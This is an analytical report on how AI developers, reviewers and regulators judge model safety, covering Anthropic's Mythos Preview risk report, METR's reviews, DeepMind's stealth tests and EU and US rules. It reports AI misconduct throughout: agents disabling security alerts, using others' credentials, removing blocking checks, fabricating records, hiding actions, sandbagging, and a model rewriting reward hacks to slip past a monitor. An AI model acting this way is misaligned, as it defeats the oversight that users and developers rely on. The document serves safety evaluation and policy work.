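Monitoring can reveal failures that nobody has written a test for. OpenAI tracks how often its monitors flag misconduct during training and uses the results to decide whether to continue, change or pause a run. It also monitors agents' work inside the company. In one case, a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent took this to include security notifications and disabled them. A test of whether agents obey instructions might have scored this as a success.

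OpenAI lists several limits to evidence from real use. The evidence depends on which tasks the models receive and which failures the monitors can detect. Rare failures may take a long time to appear, and changes in users and tasks make it hard to compare models. The work OpenAI's researchers do with the models may also differ from what other people do with them. Safeguards that block an action also hide what the model would have done next, so the better the safeguards are, the less a developer learns about how the model behaves without them.

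To make comparisons fairer, OpenAI gives different models the same starting point from a past conversation and lets each continue. For agents, another language model imitates the tools' responses, using a snapshot of the original files and the recorded tool calls. Although the task is real, inconsistencies in the imitated responses can reveal to the model being tested that it is in a simulation. OpenAI therefore has to keep checking that the results predict behaviour in live use.

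Some failures are too rare to wait for, or too dangerous to allow in real use. OpenAI gives auditor agents a lot of computing power to find them. An auditor changes the task or its surroundings, sees how the model responds and adjusts its next attempt. Auditors have found models that used other people's credentials, removed checks that blocked them, and fabricated replacements for lost records without telling the user. OpenAI can also use the failures auditors provoke to test whether its safeguards would respond. It validates the findings before building fixed tests from them, and describes this work as still maturing.

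OpenAI argues that the three methods together provide stronger evidence than any one alone. This is plausible because each covers a gap in the others. But their results can't simply be added up to get a failure rate. An auditor that finds ten failures in a million attempts to provoke them has shown that the failures are possible, not that they occur once in 100,000 ordinary uses. The methods may also miss the same failures. If language models tend to misclassify a certain kind of sabotage as an honest mistake, an AI monitor and an AI auditor could both overlook it.

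### What a track record can certify

A long period of use without serious misconduct can support a fairly precise claim about one model. If a model completes a million independent tasks without a failure of this kind, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about three in a million, as long as the monitor catches every failure. If the monitor catches only half, the bound doubles to six in a million. The bound also applies to future use only if future tasks resemble past ones. They often don't when people trust a model more after a good year and give it harder work.

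A new model has no record of real use, so developers rely partly on experience with earlier models. Anthropic argues that its models up to Opus 4.6 were not skilled enough at deception to reliably hide a coherent misaligned goal across a huge volume of use. If any of them had had such a goal, Anthropic would expect to have seen warning signs. It saw none, so it infers that its way of developing models tends to produce models without dangerous coherent goals, and that a new model developed in a similar way probably lacks such goals too.

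This is reasonable evidence, but the sample is small, because even millions of conversations with one model count as only one observation of the process that produced it. Suppose a developer has released ten models, all sound, and treats each as an independent trial of the same process. The 95% upper bound on the chance that the next model has a hidden goal is then about 26%. Lowering that bound to 0.1% would require a record of about 3,000 models, all sound. Most people would start with a more optimistic view than this calculation does, but they would have to base that optimism on an understanding of training rather than on the record.

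The argument also weakens as the jump in ability between models grows. Anthropic gave it less weight for Mythos Preview because the gap between that model and Opus 4.6 was larger than the gaps between its earlier releases. After a bigger jump, the new model is less like the earlier ones, and people use it in new ways, as Anthropic's staff did. The earlier models' track record may not cover those uses.

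A clean trial period is also weaker evidence of safety for a more capable model, because the model may be better at hiding misconduct. Suppose the initial chance of a hidden goal is 5%, and several months of monitored use would expose 90% of such goals in a model like Opus 4.6 but only 30% in a much more capable successor. If there are no false alarms, a clean period lowers the chance to about 0.5% for the older model and 3.6% for the newer one.

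Anthropic has some experimental support for its view of the process. When its researchers deliberately tried to train misaligned models, small changes to the normal training did not readily produce coherent or subtle misalignment. But they used Claude Sonnet 4, and the company says Mythos Preview's much greater ability significantly limits its confidence that the result still applies.

Developers could make a track record more useful by advancing in smaller steps, with a period of closely monitored, low-stakes use for each model. Each model would then be more like the last, and a new kind of failure would be more likely to show up while it was still minor. The early versions of Mythos Preview served a similar purpose for the final one. But smaller steps take more time, and a competitor may not be willing to go as slowly. They also don't help if someone corrupts the training data of a single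 model, which Anthropic cannot definitively rule out.

Smaller steps would also give little protection against a model that waits to misbehave. Anthropic acknowledges that a misaligned model might avoid getting caught by doing nothing harmful, or by acting only in ways that go unnoticed, for many months after release. Good behaviour, even in important work, would then be weak evidence that the model is aligned. Waiting is risky for such a model, because the developer may replace it before a good opportunity comes. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that a model no more capable than Opus 4.6 could have adopted this strategy without earlier failures that revealed the risk. That judgement depends on those models' limited skill at deception, so a developer would have to justify it again for each more capable model.

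## How developers' risk reports combine the evidence

Much of the argument in Anthropic's April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview also depends on the model's limited skill at deception. The model can do damage by any of the report's six routes only if it makes an attempt and the attempt succeeds. Anthropic assesses these two steps separately and calls them the two pillars of its estimate. It uses audits, trial use by staff, checks on training and experience with earlier models to judge whether the model would make an attempt, and evidence about monitoring and security to judge whether an attempt would succeed. It uses tests of how well the model can act covertly for both judgments.

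### Three explanations for a clean assessment

The one worrying tendency Anthropic found is that Mythos Preview sometimes gets past obstacles recklessly and, very rarely, tries to hide what it has done. Anthropic found no coherent misaligned goal and no other tendency that would significantly raise the risk.

This has three possible explanations. The model may have no further dangerous tendency, it may have one and have concealed it, or it may have one that the assessment didn't trigger often or clearly enough for anyone to notice.

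Anthropic thinks it much more likely that there is nothing further to find. It considers concealment unlikely because it doubts that Mythos Preview can keep secrets, or reason without writing its reasoning down, well enough to go undetected in every kind of test. A tendency that the tests never triggered is harder to rule out, since no assessment covers every situation. Anthropic's audit had already missed a deliberately faulty model because its trigger never came up. To look for such tendencies, the company relies on records of real work by its staff, which probably included opportunities for all six routes. It thinks the remaining danger comes mainly from changes in that work, such as a new tool that brings out behaviour nobody has seen before.

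So the claim that the model *would not* attempt harm depends on the claim that it *could not* hide a tendency to do so. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 5% chance the model has a dangerous tendency before the assessment, and that the assessment misses a fifth of such tendencies even without concealment. If the model can't conceal anything, a clean result lowers the chance to about 1%. If it can conceal half of the tendencies that would otherwise have shown, the chance falls only to about 3%. If it can conceal all of them, the chance remains 5%.

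The starting figure matters too, and Anthropic bases its own mostly on training. It describes a "moderately strong" prior belief that its training would not produce a coherent misaligned goal. To check for bad incentives, it had an early version of Mythos Preview score each training environment from 0 to 100 for how much it might reward power-seeking. None scored above 18. Staff reviewed all those above 5 and checked by hand the 0.3% of environments for which the scoring failed. Asking a model to judge the environments that shape it is somewhat circular, though the human review reduces the problem.

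Anthropic also tested the monitor it uses to detect misconduct during training. The monitor reliably caught about 90% of a set of realistic reward hacks, which are ways of earning a reward without doing the task as intended. Anthropic then asked Mythos Preview to rewrite transcripts of hacks that the monitor had caught. The model never got a hack below the threshold for a severe alert in one attempt, but it succeeded for about 40% of them when it had up to 50 attempts and could see the monitor's reasoning. Anthropic considers the second setting unrealistically hostile because the company doesn't train the model against this monitor.

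These checks can find misalignment only if it leaves a trace in the later stages of training. Anthropic lists sources of misalignment that might not leave one, such as tendencies left over from the model's initial training on text, or a model that already reasons deceptively and deliberately produces innocent-looking data.

In a critique of the argument, Redwood Research says that current assessments are not critical, because a model as capable as Mythos seems unlikely to cause a catastrophe even before any assessment is done. That may well be right about Mythos Preview, but it means that most of the reassurance comes from prior beliefs, which will be less comforting for a much more capable successor.

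### How well Mythos Preview keeps a secret

Anthropic used several tests to find out whether the model could conceal a goal.

| Test | What the model has to do | Result for Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| SHADE-Arena | Do an ordinary job and a secret side task without a monitor noticing | About 3.8% undetected success when it reasoned at length, compared with roughly 0% for earlier models |
| SHADE-Arena, with advice to be careful | The same, but attempt only tasks it is confident of hiding | Attempted a single task, with about 35% undetected success |
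| Minimal-LinuxBench | A secret side task in a private test that Anthropic considers closer to its own work | Slightly better or slightly worse than Claude Opus, depending on the setting |
| Secret password | Keep a password from an AI questioner over long conversations | Could not do so reliably, and did worse than Opus 4.6 |
| Rare action | Take a harmless action at a chosen low rate | No success without hints or an obvious source of randomness |

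The absolute numbers are low, and Anthropic concludes that Mythos Preview could not reliably carry out complex covert tasks. The 35% comes from only one task, and the same advice made the model less successful on Minimal-LinuxBench. Anthropic suggests that the difference may be a coincidence, or that SHADE-Arena makes it easier for the model to judge its chances.

The company's caveats are more troubling, because most of them suggest that the model's real ability could be higher than the tests show. In the side-task and password tests, the secret is written in the prompt, so the model can easily reveal it by accident. A goal acquired in training would not be in the prompt to leak. Anthropic also did no fine-tuning specific to these tasks, though it tried many prompts on SHADE-Arena to get the best performance and tested a variant trained to refuse less, which did slightly worse. Ordinary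 reluctance is therefore unlikely to explain the low scores, but the model could still be sandbagging for some other motive, since Mythos Preview can probably tell that these are tests.

The argument is also about passing an audit, but SHADE-Arena tests a different task. In SHADE-Arena, the model has to do something forbidden and hide it, whereas a misaligned model can pass an audit just by behaving well and not mentioning its goal. That is presumably much easier, so a 3.8% success rate on side tasks is weak evidence about the model's chance of passing an audit.

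Anthropic's best answer is that the model would have to keep up the pretence everywhere. If a model avoided giving itself away in 99% of conversations, it would have only about a 37% chance of getting through a hundred without a slip (0.99^100), and a real assessment includes many more. This calculation assumes that slips happen independently. A model that had learned never to touch the subject unless certain conditions held might not slip at all. In the password test, recent models do slip in long conversations, which supports Anthropic's answer, but the questioner in that test knows there is a password to look for.

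A model's written reasoning can omit relevant parts of its internal reasoning. According to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, Anthropic's interpretability tools showed that Mythos Preview suspected it was being tested, but didn't write this down, in about 29% of transcripts from behavioural testing. The Institute for Security and Technology describes a training episode in which the model reasoned internally about hiding its actions from a grader but didn't mention this in its written reasoning.

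Neither finding contradicts Anthropic's claim that *elaborate* reasoning has to pass through the text, because a suspicion of being tested is a simple thought. But "this is probably a test, so behave" may be all the reasoning a misaligned model needs to get through an audit, so the limit on silent reasoning gives the least protection where the argument relies on it. The limit is much more useful against a complicated plan, such as stealing the model's weights and setting up a copy on an outside server. Researchers could see the unwritten suspicion by looking inside the model, which is somewhat reassuring.

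The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) ran its own tests and found that neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, which it calls its most encouraging finding. But every model it tested could reliably tell the test scenarios from records of real use when asked to, so this result has the same weakness as Anthropic's.

### Why "moderate confidence" becomes "very low" risk

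Anthropic has moderate confidence that Mythos Preview would not attempt any of the six routes. It is less confident than it was about earlier models because Mythos Preview is more capable, somewhat better at acting covertly, and known to force its way past obstacles. That habit could lead to serious damage even if the model has no hidden goal. For example, the model might get around a security limit in a way that leaves a permanent vulnerability, or start an unmonitored copy of itself to escape a restriction on its permissions.

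Anthropic rates the overall risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models". The rating can be this low with only moderate confidence about the model's tendencies, because several things have to go wrong before anyone is harmed. A harmful attempt by the model has to get past the safeguards. Even then, the six routes only make a later disaster more likely, and Anthropic is chiefly concerned with very large increases, such as a rise of at least half in the likelihood of a global catastrophe.

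Anthropic doesn't assign a probability to any of these steps. If "moderate confidence" meant 90%, the chance of an attempt would be 10%. To keep the risk below the 0.1% that Clymer and colleagues suggest, fewer than one attempt in a hundred could then lead to catastrophe. Anthropic grades its safeguards on the six routes as weak or moderate, so the case for a risk that low would depend heavily on the judgement that a successful attempt would probably not lead to catastrophe.

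Both pillars also depend on how well the model can act covertly. If Anthropic has underestimated this ability, its audits and its monitoring are both less reliable than it thinks, and multiplying two separate estimates will make the risk look too small. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the tests understate the ability. If the tests are accurate, there is a 1% chance of an attempt and a 10% chance that it succeeds. If they understate it, the chances are 5% and 60%. Averaging each probability across the two cases and then multiplying gives 1.8% × 20%, or 0.36%. Multiplying within each case and then averaging gives 0.68%, nearly twice as high. These numbers are made up, but the first method always underestimates the risk when the same mistake weakens both pillars.

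Anthropic doesn't claim the argument will last. It reports errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security, and says its standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable models. It would also give a much more capable model with the same tendencies a higher risk rating.

### How Anthropic came to argue this way

Anthropic first attempted such an argument for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Its pilot report (Anthropic, 2025) covered only "sabotage risk", the risk that a model's own actions contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. It excluded harm driven mainly by people and lesser faults such as flattery.

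In the talk *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Bowman (2025) says that Anthropic originally planned to rest its case on three largely independent arguments: that the model was not capable of catastrophic sabotage, that it did not intend any, and that safeguards would catch it if it tried. None of these arguments was strong enough.

The capability argument had become dubious, because models could already do "a lot of quite scary things" if nobody was watching. The alignment argument almost worked. Bowman was fairly convinced that the models had no hidden malign intentions, but he couldn't rule out that some odd context might make a model act out of character in a single conversation and give it a chance to do damage. He thought that no leading developer yet had all the infrastructure needed for control.

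Anthropic instead listed nine routes to catastrophe and defended a few dozen smaller claims about them. This took about six months and produced a report of some 60 pages. Most of that time was spent asking staff who would notice if a model did something strange, whom they would tell, and how quickly anyone would respond. Anthropic also found that an obscure problem with file permissions, which nobody had been tracking, mattered for two or three of the routes. Finding such problems is a benefit of writing the report, whether or not it convinces an outsider.

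Bowman prefers the name "risk report" to "safety case", because in other industries a safety case implies methods that rest on decades of failure statistics. He doesn't think AI safety has reached that level.

By April 2026, Anthropic was again dividing its argument into pillars, but it used only two. The capability argument was no longer a separate pillar and had become part of the other two, as the claim that Mythos Preview is too poor at covert action to fool the audits or the monitors.

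### What METR accepted and disputed

METR, the outside organisation that later attacked Anthropic's monitoring, reviewed the pilot report without pay. It received an uncensored copy, sample data from Anthropic's alignment tests, and a draft critique by a separate team inside the company (METR, 2025). METR agreed that the risk was very low, though it disputed some details. It also conceded that its way of reviewing would not hold up if a developer tried to game the process.

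METR's next review, of the report on Claude Opus 4.6, shows more clearly how an outsider can accept a conclusion while doubting the argument for it. Anthropic made four general claims, and the *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) graded each claim and the conclusion.

| Anthropic's claim about Opus 4.6 | METR on the reasoning | METR on the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's standard training is relatively unlikely to produce dangerous coherent goals | Significant issues | Mostly agrees |
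| The alignment assessment found no evidence of such goals | Sufficient | Agrees |
| The model is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment | Significant issues | Uncertain |
| Limits on silent reasoning and long-term planning make ambitious harm very difficult under the safeguards | Significant issues | Agrees |
| Overall, the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions is very low but not negligible | Significant issues | Agrees |

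Of these claims, METR was uncertain only about the one on hiding, which became important for Mythos Preview two months later. It objected that Anthropic had not used strong elicitation, such as fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, when measuring the model's ability to obscure its actions. It also thought Anthropic relied heavily on artificial tests and honeypots without examining in depth how evaluation awareness affected the results. METR knew of some minor misbehaviour that the alignment assessment had missed, and suspected there was more.

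METR had similar doubts about the evidence on what Opus 4.6 could do by itself, which came mainly from a small survey of Anthropic's staff. METR didn't trust the survey to catch new and worrying abilities. It also wanted more predictions that could be proved wrong, and noted that Anthropic never said how much misbehaviour, or what kind, would count against its claim that the model had no dangerous goals. A regulator would have the same complaint, since nobody can check a claim without being told what would refute it.

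METR still agreed with the conclusion, partly because of evidence from outside the report. METR (2026) says it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Mythos Preview had no such record in April because Anthropic had released it only to a small set of customers, so anyone who shared METR's doubts about hiding had less outside evidence to rely on.

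Anthropic's April report does better on some of these points. METR had learned that the automated check for power-seeking incentives failed on 4% of training environments for Opus 4.6, compared with 0.3% for Mythos Preview. METR had also objected that misalignment could arise outside reinforcement learning, and the April report discusses several ways this could happen. Anthropic no longer used a staff survey as evidence that the model's abilities were limited, because it no longer claimed they were very limited. But it still did no fine-tuning for most of the tests of covert ability.

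During the review, Anthropic also told METR privately that its SHADE-Arena experiments with Opus 4.6 had methodological faults, and that the model had probably done worse than reported. METR became slightly less worried about the model and slightly more inclined to expect undiscovered errors elsewhere in the report. Anthropic later doubted that Mythos Preview had sandbagged, partly because scores on the side-task tests rise plausibly from one generation to the next. That trend may be unreliable if Anthropic had not corrected the older scores by then.

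METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. After the break-ins disclosed in July, Anthropic signed an agreement for METR to investigate them over an initial eight weeks. The agreement gives METR transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows Anthropic's employees to share confidential information with it, so METR can look for problems beyond those Anthropic chose to write about.

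### Google DeepMind's argument from inability

Google DeepMind has tried a simpler argument that makes no claim about a model's goals. Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues, in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, argue that a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it had both basic situational awareness and the stealth of the top 5% of people. They reason that ordinary oversight, such as code review and security monitoring, has historically stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company, so an AI system under similar oversight would need similar skill. By this argument, a model that lacks either ability is safe even if it is misaligned.

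They built five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. In one stealth test, the model manages a person's email and has to make that person miss a meeting without leaving evidence. In a typical test of situational awareness, the model can't finish its task until it finds and changes a setting that nobody has mentioned. Every test gives the model an explicit goal, so the tests measure ability rather than inclination.

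Phuong and colleagues also state in advance when their argument would no longer hold. It covers a model and its immediate successors unless the model passes at least four of the five stealth tests and at least nine of the other eleven tests. They tested seven models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and reported passes on two stealth tests and three tests of situational awareness.

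No model managed to sabotage the meeting in 50 attempts, which puts the 95% upper bound on a model's success rate at about 6%. Sabotage succeeded more often in another test, where people had to choose between two job applicants. They almost always chose the better applicant when they had no assistant or a neutral one, but when the assistant secretly worked against them, they chose the wrong applicant in 35% to 56% of sessions. The Gemini models were at least as good at misleading people as human researchers were.

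Anthropic gave no comparable threshold in April. It did not say whether a stealth success rate of 10% or 30%, instead of 3.8%, would have overturned its conclusion. Phuong and colleagues have also published their tests, so outsiders can run them. But the researchers admit that their thresholds are somewhat arbitrary, and some of their human comparisons involve only five people. They tuned their prompts only for the Gemini models and did no fine-tuning, so a model that sandbagged or needed better prompts would have looked safer than it was.

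Outside reviewers later spent about four person-months examining this argument. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) praise it as unusually explicit, but they couldn't establish exactly what the claim was or what use it covered. A certificate would have to state both. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" or said whether the "model" included its tools and memory. Nor had it said whether "internal deployment" meant use by a few research teams or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The reviewers also couldn't tell whether the argument had played any part in the decision to deploy Gemini 2.5.

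They also disputed the premise about stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, a bad software release cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million within 45 minutes. Neither failure required stealth, because a single change passed through ordinary controls and did its damage at once.

These examples weaken the premise but don't quite refute it. Knight Capital lost less than $1 billion, the reviewers' threshold for severe harm. Both cases were also accidents, and a model that meant to cause such a failure would have to make the change look innocent. That takes some stealth, but probably much less than the top 5% of people have.

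The argument depends on models lacking certain skills, but Barrett and colleagues also point out that developers are deliberately improving some of those skills, because a useful agent has to understand its own situation. Models like those that broke into Hugging Face seem unlikely to fail most of the situational awareness tests. Without those failures, the argument would depend on the stealth tests alone.

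### Making the case earlier

A risk report can influence a decision only if it is finished before the decision is made. Anthropic released Opus 4 in May 2025 and published the pilot report in the autumn. It published the report on Mythos Preview when it announced the model, but staff had already been using the model for some time. OpenAI has gone further and now requires a safety review before internal use begins.

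The earlier a developer makes its case, the less evidence it has. Early on, it has no records of real work that might reveal tendencies the evaluations didn't trigger, and no weeks of uneventful public use like those that reassured METR. Its case therefore has to depend more on what the model can't do and on the safeguards around it. OpenAI's reliance on sandboxing during research is an example, but its sandbox failed in July, so a reviewer would want evidence that the new one works.

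### What changed in Anthropic's later reports

Anthropic's overall ratings changed less than its arguments did.

| Report | Models | Routes to damage | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, 2025 | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | 9 | Very low but not negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 8 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 6 | Very low, but higher than for previous models |

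The April list was shorter partly because Anthropic left out routes that depend on outside customers, who had little access to Mythos Preview. METR (2025) and the later review both accepted a rating of "very low but not negligible" for the earlier models. Since the scale has no numbers, a reader can't tell how much higher the April rating was, or how far the risk would have to rise before Anthropic stopped calling it very low.

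The August 2026 report covers two more models inside the company. According to thezvi, one is broadly similar to Mythos Preview and Mythos 5. The other, which is for internal use only, is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, but the improvement is smaller than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. The problems thezvi lists from the report include considerable grading pressure on models' written reasoning, training directly on misaligned behaviour, and unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. The grading pressure matters for the April argument because it could teach a model to leave out the thoughts that Anthropic expected it to reveal.

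The company's doubts about its tests also grew. In April, it said there was a low risk that evaluation awareness had undermined its conclusions, citing real use and its experiments with suppressing that awareness. In the risk report that Kumari covered in early September, the company accepts that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, and that its methods for measuring this are imperfect.

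It also gives two reasons why a model might sandbag. The model might be reluctant to behave dishonestly, or it might want to improve its chances of release or reduce the monitoring it faces. Either motive could produce a low score on a test of secret-keeping. An honest model would then look less capable of deception than it is, which does little harm as long as it stays honest. But a scheming model would look the same, and an evaluator couldn't tell the two apart from the score alone.

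By then, the break-ins had exposed a different weakness, since the audits of Mythos 5 had not warned of such severe misalignment. Anthropic has no evidence that Mythos 5 concealed anything. The simpler explanation is that the audits never put the model in a situation that brought out the behaviour, a possibility that the April argument had done the least to rule out. Even a model that is bad at keeping secrets can pass an audit this way, so better tests of secret-keeping would not have helped.

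Anthropic plans to build more realistic tests from transcripts of real internal work. It also intends to keep using arguments that don't depend on realistic tests, such as those based on monitoring models in use. This is sensible because monitoring can catch a tendency that no test has triggered. But if models can also find the gaps in their monitoring, it will be least effective for the models that are best at recognising tests.

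## What laws and company policies accept as proof of safety

So far, developers have mostly decided for themselves when the evidence in a risk report is good enough. A regulator could instead require a developer to show that it ran certain tests, followed a certain process, or had a model that reached a certain level of safety. A required level of safety would come closest to a certificate, but only if somebody other than the developer set the level and could check whether the model met it. Recent rules in Europe and the United States mostly require tests and processes.

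| Rule | Status | What a developer has to show |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Binding since August 2025 | It tested the model, and assessed and reduced the risks |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary way to comply with Article 55 | It followed a set process, and the risk is acceptable by criteria it wrote itself |
| Illinois SB 315 | Binding, with audits from 2028 | It published a safety framework and followed it |
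| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Signed in September 2026 | Nothing, unless it volunteers for an outside review |
| White House accord | Voluntary, signed in September 2026 | It has internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee |

### Europe lets developers define acceptable risk

Article 55 of the EU AI Act, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, including with adversarial attacks, and to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level". It doesn't specify how much risk may remain.

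The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) drafted for the European Commission, sets out detailed rules. Companies that sign the code can use it to demonstrate compliance with their obligations under the EU AI Act, although following it is not "conclusive evidence of compliance". The chapter's central rule is that a signatory may develop, release or use a model only "if the systemic risks stemming from the model are determined to be acceptable".

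The signatory makes this determination itself, so the requirement does not impose a particular level of safety. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that developers decide what level of risk is acceptable but have to define it in advance. This makes it harder to change the limit after a bad result. A developer can still revise its criteria if it records how and why.

The developer must set measurable tiers for four risks, including loss of control. These tiers are "defined in terms of model capabilities, and may additionally incorporate model propensities". So a developer has to define how capable a model can become before it needs stronger safeguards, but it doesn't have to define how often the model may misbehave.

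Signatories do have to test propensities. An appendix in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the Code, lists ten of them, including misalignment with human intent, "lawlessness", harmful resistance to changes in the model's goals, and collusion with other AI systems. Evaluators must use methods that minimise the risk of sandbagging. They must also test safeguards under attack, and the testing must be more thorough the more the release decision depends on those safeguards. The examples are jailbreaking and fine-tuning attacks, which people carry out, so a company could probably satisfy this rule without a control evaluation in which the model is the attacker.

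None of these tests has a numerical pass mark. A developer may express its risk estimate as a percentage or as a word such as "moderate". It must leave a safety margin that accounts for weak elicitation and the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". That phrase is the closest the Code comes to requiring a detection rate. A developer whose audit had missed a planted fault would presumably need a wider margin, but the Code doesn't specify how much wider.

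The Code also has an exemption that works badly for hidden tendencies. A developer can skip independent outside evaluation if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. The new model must score no higher on capability benchmarks, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. For propensities, there must be no *known* differences that could foreseeably raise the risk, and no other reasonable grounds for concern. If retraining gave a model a new hidden goal without improving its scores, the developer could honestly claim the exemption, and outside evaluators who might have found the goal would not test it.

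### American laws check whether a company keeps its promises

Illinois's governor signed SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026. It requires an annual independent audit of developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) says this audit requirement goes further than earlier laws in California and New York.

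From 2028, these developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten matters, including setting thresholds for whether a model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk" and managing the risk that a model used inside the company will get around oversight. Under the law, the company decides what each approach contains.

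The auditor then performs an "independent audit of compliance with the requirements of this Section" and reports whether the developer has "substantially complied". The law sets no standard of safety for the model, so a company with a weak framework could pass while releasing a dangerous model. Companies also have a reason to keep their frameworks vague, because a company that promised its monitors would catch 95% of attacks could fail, while a promise of "appropriate monitoring" is almost impossible to break. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, which may expose some of the vagueness.

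Illinois also prohibits any "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk", unless it was made reasonably and in good faith. A "very low" risk rating would be hard to challenge under this rule, because nobody can show it is false without knowing what probability it stands for.

A model's tendencies matter more once something has gone wrong. A developer must report within 72 hours if a model has used deception to subvert its controls in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. The duty doesn't cover deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it, so a developer doesn't have to report urgently when a model fails a honeypot test. This exception is sensible, since developers might otherwise run fewer such tests.

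California already requires large developers to publish frameworks and can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate their own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two more bills, according to MLex's *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits* (2026). SB 813 sets up a process for approving "independent verification organizations" to assess AI models, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors. An article republished by the California State Senate describes the result as infrastructure for voluntary review. An earlier version of AB 1405, summarised by CalMatters, gave the state until January 2029 to open the register. In MLex (2026), the policy analyst Justine Gluck calls the laws a first step towards audit requirements.

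*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) surveyed experts about independent safety assessments of models before release. Between 62% and 87% of them, depending on the type of risk, agreed that such assessments would reduce the risk, and 98% thought them technically feasible. The Illinois audit differs from these assessments because it examines whether a company complied with the law, and it happens once a year, whether or not a release is due.

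The White House accord is weaker still. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but no court can enforce it.

### Company policies have no pass mark for good behaviour

Illinois requires companies to follow their own frameworks, so the standard of proof depends largely on what those frameworks contain. The three leading developers differ in how they use evidence about tendencies and safeguards.

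OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework offers the clearest way for evidence from alignment, propensity and control evaluations to support a release. For a given route to harm, a single claim about a model's safeguards or its values may be enough. The framework sets no numerical pass mark for either kind of claim. OpenAI's staff review the evidence, and its leadership decides whether to release the model.

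Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, published in September 2025 and compared with the EU Code by Future of Life Institute (2025), is organised around "critical capability levels". At these levels, a model could do severe harm without extra protection. A model that reaches one needs a safety case before public release, and the company judges whether the case is adequate. The framework's approach to misalignment is more tentative and relies partly on monitoring the model's written reasoning. Google DeepMind's most explicit numerical thresholds are in Phuong and colleagues' research on stealth and situational awareness, and they concern what a model can do, not what it tends to do.

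Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Version 3 relies on risk reports, so the argument for safety can rest largely on evidence about a model's tendencies, as it did for Mythos Preview. The ratings in those reports have no probabilities attached. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company had also dropped its pledge to pause development when its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

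A condition of that kind does not depend on whether the model is safe. A rival's progress could change what a developer is willing to do even if the evidence about its model stayed the same. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measured risk relative to competitors, and they warned that standards across the industry could weaken together.

Before Anthropic's rewrite, their review scored twelve frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions, and most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions like pausing development. Most also scored near zero for committing to look for previously unknown risks,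 which is the purpose of an alignment audit.

The reviewers acknowledge that low scores are partly to be expected in a young field. But a company that adopted the best existing practice on every point would have scored 54%, so most companies could have promised considerably more without inventing new practices.

### What an auditor could check in a "very low" rating

Suppose the company with the invoice agent gives an outside auditor a report with a risk rating of "very low". The auditor could check some of the claims behind that rating directly.

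| Claim in the report | How the auditor could check it | Access needed | What remains judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent behaved safely in 999 of 1,000 honeypots | Score the records again and repeat the test | All transcripts, the scoring rules and the model | Whether the agent behaved well because it recognised the test |
| Training never rewarded the agent for harmless-looking reasoning | Inspect the reward code and training logs | Complete training records | Very little, if the records are complete |
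| The monitor catches 99% of attacks | Plant new attacks among ordinary work | The monitor as the company actually runs it | Whether the agent could devise better attacks |
| The agent is too bad at keeping secrets to fool an audit | Train a copy to keep secrets, then test it | Permission to fine-tune the model | Whether the training drew out its full ability |
| An audit would probably have found a hidden goal | Plant faults in copies and repeat the audit blind | The weights, the audit tools and enough computing power | Whether natural faults resemble planted ones |
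| The overall risk is very low | Check that the conclusion follows, and ask what would change it | The unredacted report and the staff who wrote it | How likely an attack is, and how much risk is acceptable |

Even the simple checks need more material than a developer might offer. The EU Code requires at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation. If the scoring is wrong in 1% of transcripts, five samples have about a 5% chance of including an error (1 − 0.99⁵). The auditor would need about 300 samples for a 95% chance. The EU's AI Office, which enforces these rules, can ask for a larger set.

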